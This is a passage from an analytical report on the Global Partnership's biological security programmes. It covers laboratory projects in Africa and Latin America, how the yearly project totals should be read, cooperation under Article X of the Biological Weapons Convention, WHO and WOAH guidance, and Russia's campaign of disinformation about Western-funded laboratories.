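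According to Global Affairs Canada's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Capacity Building at the Africa Centres for Disease Control*, the ministry will measure improved coordination by the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their readiness for epidemics. This is a weak test of one grant because a country's score can rise through its own spending or another donor's project, and can fall for reasons unrelated to laboratories. The consultants who evaluated Canada's programme had the same difficulty with such datasets, which lagged behind events and did not relate directly to the projects Canada had funded.

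### Laboratories in Tanzania and training in Latin America

Finland's work in Tanzania is one of the longest-running projects on the SIMBA list. Between 2014 and 2024, the Finnish military's medical centre and Tanzania's veterinary laboratory agency set up qPCR testing in five regional laboratories. The method identifies an organism by copying and measuring its genetic material. The partners also trained laboratory staff in diagnostics, biosafety and biosecurity. A third phase, from 2025 to 2028, is developing mobile laboratories for remote areas.

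Laboratory accreditation provides a more informative measure of success for a larger programme in West Africa. Germany's development bank has financed laboratories there since 2018, including more than €20 million for equipment and supplies. The programme supports 25 laboratories in nine countries, and nine laboratories in its network have been accredited under international quality standards. Accreditation requires outside assessors to check how a laboratory works, so it is stronger evidence than a delivery note or an attendance list. The Partnership describes the programme as closely aligned with SIMBA's aims.

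The training case comes from Latin America, where the Organization of American States held seven courses for laboratory staff and scientists between April and September 2023, in Paraguay, Panama, the Dominican Republic, Colombia, Argentina, Uruguay and Chile. The European Union, a member of the Partnership, paid for them as part of a project to help the region carry out Resolution 1540. About 30 people attended each course, or roughly 210 in all. The organisers also produced two free online courses in Spanish with the University of Maryland. The Global Partnership article on the project reports attendance but no test scores or later laboratory inspections. It also describes the terrorist threat to biosecurity in Latin America as relatively low, so the courses probably do more to prevent accidents than attacks.

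### What the yearly totals measure

Donors can report a project for the Programming Annex once it has begun. The value of reported projects rose from about $1.92 billion for 2024 to about $3.13 billion for 2025, although members reported fewer projects. The figures are from the Global Partnership's *GP Annex* page and cover nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cross-cutting work combined.

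| Year | Projects | Value in US dollars | Members reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 295 | nearly 1.1 billion | 18 |
| 2019 | 182 | 534 million | not given |
| 2020 | 245 | 669 million | 14 |
| 2021 | 181 | 477 million | 10 |
| 2022 | 282 | 2.1 billion | 17 |
| 2023 | 319 | 2 billion | 25 |
| 2024 | 424 | 1.92 billion | 18 |
| 2025 | 344 | 3.13 billion | 15 |

Biology accounts for about a third of recent projects. In 2024 it had 153 of the 424 projects, or 36 per cent. For 2025 Davenport says only that there were "more than 100" biology projects, but she also reports that nearly half of the year's 344 projects were nuclear or radiological and 56 were chemical. That leaves perhaps 120 to 130 for biology and cross-cutting work combined.

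The share of the money that goes to biological projects is unknown because the Partnership's published totals are not broken down by weapon type. Multiplying the $3.13 billion by the biological share of projects would be misleading, since a training course and the protection of a nuclear power station each count as one project. Canada publishes a breakdown for its own programme, which spent C$237 million on 114 biological projects between the 2018–19 and 2023–24 financial years, about 45 per cent of its total spending. But the biological spending includes extra money for the COVID-19 pandemic, and the programme also covers conventional weapons, which are outside the Partnership's remit, so Canada's share is a poor guide to what other members spend.

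The totals also depend on which members report. Between 2021 and 2022 the reported value more than quadrupled, while the number of reporting members rose from 10 to 17. Some of that increase may be work already under way in countries that had not reported it. The Partnership labels one version of the Annex for 2024 as including Germany and the European Union, which suggests that an earlier version left them out.

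It is also unclear what the values represent. The average reported project was worth about $4.5 million in 2024 and $9.1 million in 2025. A few very large projects could explain the increase, as could a change in how members value work that lasts several years. For example, Canada's C$7.5 million for Africa CDC could be counted in full in 2025 or spread over four calendar years. The Annex page does not explain which method members use, or whether a project with four donors counts once or four times.

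These figures don't measure how many projects resulted from matchmaking. Members report their threat reduction work whether or not it began that way, and Finland was already working in Tanzania years before SIMBA existed. To judge the process, outsiders would need to know how many proposals reached the portal, how many found a donor, and how many of those would have gone ahead anyway. Members could probably provide the first two numbers from the portal's records without revealing sensitive information about laboratories.

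## How does the group work with the WHO, the Biological Weapons Convention and other bodies?

The biological group has no budget for paying other organisations, so grants, equipment and training come from individual governments. The group can offer a seat at its meetings and a set of agreed aims, and the Partnership's members can submit joint papers to treaty conferences. Official documents often credit the whole Partnership with funding that comes from some of its members. For example, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), the convention's secretariat, describes a project in Africa as having "funding from the Global Partnership", when four of the 31 members are backing it.

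### Why Article X matters to donors

Article X of the BWC gives every member state the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for the peaceful use of biology, and a duty to facilitate that exchange. States must also apply the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development. Richard Guthrie, whose reports on the treaty's meetings go back to 2006, calls this a "key bargain" in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Countries give up biological weapons and accept controls on hostile uses of biology, and in return the controls should not hold back peaceful science. The article does not specify how much help a rich country owes, who chooses the projects, or who decides whether a country has done enough.

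A donor that equips a veterinary laboratory in Kenya, for example, can defend the cost at home as protection against terrorism and present the same work in Geneva as fulfilment of Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention. The second argument matters because many developing countries judge the treaty partly by what it brings them. Donors need their agreement, since the treaty's meetings decide by consensus.

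The Partnership's members have made this case in several papers. In a November 2017 paper, they called for a stronger programme of work, with expert-level discussions on a balanced set of topics leading to factual reports and recommendations for the treaty's yearly meetings. They called cooperation under Article X critical to building the world's capacity to respond to biological threats. They had also paid into the treaty's sponsorship programme, which helps delegates from developing countries attend. States agreed on a programme of expert meetings that December, though it is impossible to tell how much the paper contributed.

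The Global Partnership also issued lists of its members' Article X projects in December 2017 and December 2018. Canada's *International Activities of Global Partnership Member Countries related to Article X* (2022) lists 311 projects from 2017 to 2022, together worth more than US$1.6 billion. Twenty of the 31 members funded or carried out these projects. Unlike the published totals from the Partnership's yearly Annex, the list gives details of each project, including the country responsible, its partners, the value and the dates.

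Those details show how broadly the donors interpret Article X. The European Union reported €10 million for strengthening African laboratories against COVID-19 and other epidemics. Sweden reported 10 million kronor, about €1 million, for a consortium that trains researchers at African universities. Britain included £25,000 for the work of Professor Harper, the British expert "leading" the Partnership's biosecurity sub-working group. Harper later co-chaired a group within SIMBA, the African programme. All of this fits under an article about peaceful biology, though much of it is only distantly connected with weapons.

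The $1.6 billion is also better understood as the value of all the work in which members had a part, rather than the amount donors spent in those years. Some projects started in 2016 and others run until 2026, yet the list gives a single value for each. Italy included a €626,881 project on African veterinary laboratories that the UN's food and agriculture agency paid for. The list also includes a British-backed seminar for laboratory staff that had not yet taken place.

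In August 2023 Japan, Canada and Germany made the same argument in new talks on strengthening the treaty. They cited the 311 projects and said that such cooperation reduces the danger from natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. They offered to share the Partnership's experience with other countries but did not propose any new obligation on donors.

### A secretariat of four people

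The BWC has a small support unit in Geneva, whereas the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has inspectors and laboratories. The treaty's member states pay for the unit, which was created in 2006 and enlarged from three staff to four by the 2022 review conference. It prepares meetings, collects the yearly declarations in which states describe their laboratories and outbreaks, encourages more countries to join the treaty, and runs a database of requests for and offers of help.

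Partnership members pay for some work that such a small office could not otherwise do. In August 2026, 33 experts from developing countries attended the treaty talks through the sponsorship programme. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the money came from Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Britain and the European Union. All six belong to the Partnership, but each contributed separately.

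The largest joint effort is the four-donor project in Africa, which Canada entered in the 2022 list at C$3 million. The project helps governments write laws, prepare their yearly declarations and appoint an official to handle treaty business. In November 2024 Morocco hosted Burkina Faso and Mali to compare how each applies the treaty. Workshops followed in 2025 on legislation (Mauritania), coordination between institutions (Tunisia) and the declarations (Comoros).

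Comoros had joined the BWC only that February, as its 188th member. When the project was being planned, eight African countries were outside the treaty. By August 2025, only eight countries worldwide remained outside it, at most five of them African. The project may have helped, but joining a treaty depends on domestic politics, and the secretariat has not tried to separate the project's influence from other causes.

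Global Affairs Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC)* (2026) records a separate Canadian grant of C$4.5 million to the UN's disarmament office, from March 2026 to March 2029. The grant covers much the same activities in Africa and extends them to Southeast Asia and the Pacific. The joint project is due to end in 2026, so this work in Africa may then depend heavily on Canada.

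### The case for binding rules

Many developing countries object that donors' projects do not address the harder part of Article X, which is trade. The Non-Aligned Movement's *BTWC Article X Compliance Mechanism for the Eighth Review Conference* (2016), which Venezuela submitted for this large group of mostly developing states, proposes that every country promise never to restrict sales of medicines, vaccines, diagnostics, biological agents or equipment for peaceful purposes. A country refused such goods could challenge the refusal, perhaps before a standing body.

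The movement also proposed a Cooperation Committee to monitor and review what states do under Article X. Its tasks would include addressing the mismatch between the help donors offer and the help countries request. According to the paper, the treaty's assistance database, which was meant to match offers with requests, is ineffective.

Iran has taken up both demands. In 2023 it told the treaty's members that it had submitted its own detailed plan for a Cooperation Committee. Two years later its ambassador in Geneva, Bahreini (2025), called sanctions "clearly incompatible" with Article X and argued that the countries imposing them must lift them. He also wanted a legally binding agreement that would verify compliance, settle disputes and make export controls multilateral. Talks on such an agreement began in the 1990s but stopped in 2001, for which Bahreini blamed the United States.

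The list of 311 projects does not address these complaints, because it records what donors chose to support but not which requests they turned down or how many export licences they refused. A training course in a neighbouring country would not help a hospital that cannot buy a diagnostic machine because of sanctions.

But a promise never to restrict trade would be dangerous. Article III of the BWC forbids states from helping anyone acquire biological weapons, and the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or an agent for an attack. Sellers must be able to refuse buyers they have good reason to distrust. An independent review of refusals would be easier to defend than a ban on them, but exporting countries want to keep the final decision. The donors' projects are therefore evidence of cooperation under Article X, but they don't prove that donors meet all of its terms.

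Chile, Jordan and the Philippines belong to both the Partnership and the Non-Aligned Movement, and Jordan co-sponsored the 2022 list.

### Where the treaty talks stand

The 2022 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention set up its own working group, separate from the Partnership's, to strengthen the treaty. The conference also decided to develop two permanent mechanisms, one for cooperation under Article X and one for reviewing new science. Canada and the Philippines, both Partnership members, coordinated the drafting of the cooperation mechanism. A plan to adopt both mechanisms at a special conference in 2025 had wide support until December 2024, when Russia objected that the talks' mandate did not allow it.

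Under the draft that delegates discussed in August 2026, a small steering group would oversee cooperation, a larger advisory group would be open to wider participation, and donors could pay into a trust fund. India recalled that compulsory contributions were originally meant to finance the fund, but negotiators dropped that plan while seeking consensus.

Partnership members that had signed joint papers on Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) disagreed over who may help finance it. The European Union is a major donor but is not a party to the BWC. The United States opposed accepting money from anyone but the treaty's member states. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute if the Union could not.

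By the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, either formally or in informal meetings. The figure overstates how close the talks were to success, because the remaining passages included some of the hardest subjects, such as sanctions, the trust fund and the role of consensus. Agreement on individual paragraphs also lapses if the whole text fails. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

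The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the treaty still had no dedicated cooperation mechanism and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The treaty's annual meeting, from 14 to 16 December, is due to set dates for the next review conference in 2027.

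An agreement would give countries another place to ask for help, overseen by recipients as well as donors. Guthrie suggests judging it partly by whether it attracts additional money. If the talks fail, Partnership members can continue their projects, but their critics will have more reason to complain that Article X depends on donors' goodwill.

### WHO guidance and the American withdrawal

The WHO gives the Partnership technical standards that donors could not easily produce themselves. A laboratory director may distrust advice from a foreign defence ministry but accept the same advice from the WHO. Individual Partnership members have paid for some of the work on these standards, which the WHO issues under its own authority.

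The Global Partnership credits Canada's threat reduction programme with supporting the WHO's *Global Guidance Framework for the Responsible Use of Life Sciences*, published in September 2022. The framework is meant to help governments and research institutions prevent accidents and misuse without giving up the benefits of research. Canada also supported a WHO study of emerging technologies and their possible misuse in 2021, and a second report on new technologies in 2023. This work closely matches the group's Deliverable on responsible science, although the grants came from Canada alone.

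In May 2024, the WHO's member states adopted a resolution on managing biological risks in laboratories. A month later, the WHO published its *Laboratory Biosecurity Guidance* with support from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction. The guidance covers physical and organisational measures, such as those that protect dangerous organisms from theft or misuse. Donors can use it as a common standard when they design projects, but neither the guidance nor the resolution allows the Partnership to inspect laboratories.

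The WHO also has a Technical Advisory Group on the Health–Security Interface, the area where public health overlaps with policing and defence. The Partnership publicised the WHO's call for members in April 2025 and a summary of the advisory group's annual meeting that September, but it does not appear to fund the advisory group or choose its members.

The United States left the WHO in January 2026, a year after announcing its withdrawal. The Partnership has not published an assessment of how this affects the biological group. The United States remains in the Partnership, so American officials can still meet WHO staff at its meetings. The WHO-run surveillance programme in Africa depends on Canadian and British money, and its partners met in Johannesburg three months after the United States left. Future guidance is probably at greater risk, because the United States supported the 2024 text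 and another donor would have to replace that support.

### Animal health, police and the Global Health Security Agenda

The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) has supplied expertise since the group's earliest days. At a Partnership meeting in Washington in January 2012, Hamilton described how WOAH sets laboratory standards and requires its members to report important diseases (*Strengthening biological security worldwide*, 2012). He called animals "biosensors" because sick livestock may be the first sign of an outbreak, whether natural or deliberate.

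Hamilton also presented the organisation's "twinning" projects, which pair an experienced laboratory with one that wants to improve. In 2008, a British laboratory began working with a Turkish one on brucellosis, a disease that passes from livestock to people. By 2011 the partners were holding a regional meeting and testing the accuracy of other laboratories, and WOAH had more than 30 twinning projects. WOAH also receives money from individual members. Italy, for example, put an estimated €1.45 million through it for a network of African veterinary institutions between 2018 and 2022.

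INTERPOL, the group's Friend of the Chair, contributes knowledge of criminal investigation. In April 2026 it joined WOAH in Dar es Salaam to train veterinary and police officials from nine countries, according to the Global Partnership. Participants practised managing a biological crime scene and preserving the chain of custody, the record of who has handled each piece of evidence. Each country also drafted a plan for joint investigations. The following month, Kenyan officials worked through a simulated deliberate release of bird flu at a WOAH-supported exercise in Mombasa.

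These exercises put into practice the duty to "investigate" that members added to the Deliverables in 2025. Vets and police were working together before then. In 2020, Canada was funding a joint project of WOAH, INTERPOL and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization against attacks on farming.

The group has a looser connection with the Global Health Security Agenda, which has a programme on biosafety and biosecurity. The Agenda's *Biosecurity and Biosafety* proposes pairing countries that need support with donors and suggests that this "could be done" with the Partnership's biological group, but it does not report any resulting pairings. In 2023 Japan, Canada and Germany still described the Deliverables as consistent with both the BWC and the Agenda. The Global Partnership has since removed the Agenda from its Deliverables page without explaining the change there.

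### Russia's laboratory allegations

Western governments have openly funded public health laboratories in Ukraine, Georgia and other former Soviet countries. Russia claims that some of this work was a cover for biological weapons. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a long-standing Russian campaign against Western "biolabs" that escalated sharply in 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

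That year Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of breaking the BWC. It obtained a formal consultative meeting under Article V, only the second in the treaty's history, and then became the first country to invoke Article VI, which lets a state ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The Council rejected the Russian case, as the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* notes. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

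Ukraine and the United States replied that the laboratories did ordinary public health work and that their cooperation had been public for years. Several other Partnership members, including Canada, Norway and South Korea, argued that such projects were good examples of Article X in practice and that false accusations could frighten countries away from them.

Laboratories need samples of a disease to diagnose it, so the presence of dangerous pathogens in an American-funded laboratory is not evidence of a weapons programme. No international body has confirmed Russia's accusation. But the BWC has no inspectors who could visit a laboratory and publicly clear it, so the accusation is hard to settle. In August 2026 Russia was still pressing for the treaty talks to consider its proposal on military laboratories abroad.

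A 2026 study of such claims in Africa by the Partnership's counter-disinformation initiative covered news, broadcasts and social media in the Central African Republic, Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Libya, Mali, Mauritania, Nigeria and South Africa. Nigeria was the main target. Various sources claimed that American or Ukrainian weapons programmes had moved there and reported invented outbreaks, including of mpox. Many of the stories started in Russian-language state or allied media and then appeared in English or French with local details.

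The researchers found fewer claims about Western laboratories in Mali and Libya, where Russian forces were already present, than in countries without Russian forces. They concluded that Russia uses the stories where it is trying to gain influence. This is plausible, and the initiative reports a similar pattern from earlier work on NATO's eastern flank. But eight countries are too few to rule out other explanations. For example, Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa have large media markets, which would produce more stories in any case. The published summary does not report how many people believed the claims, or whether any government refused a laboratory project because of them.
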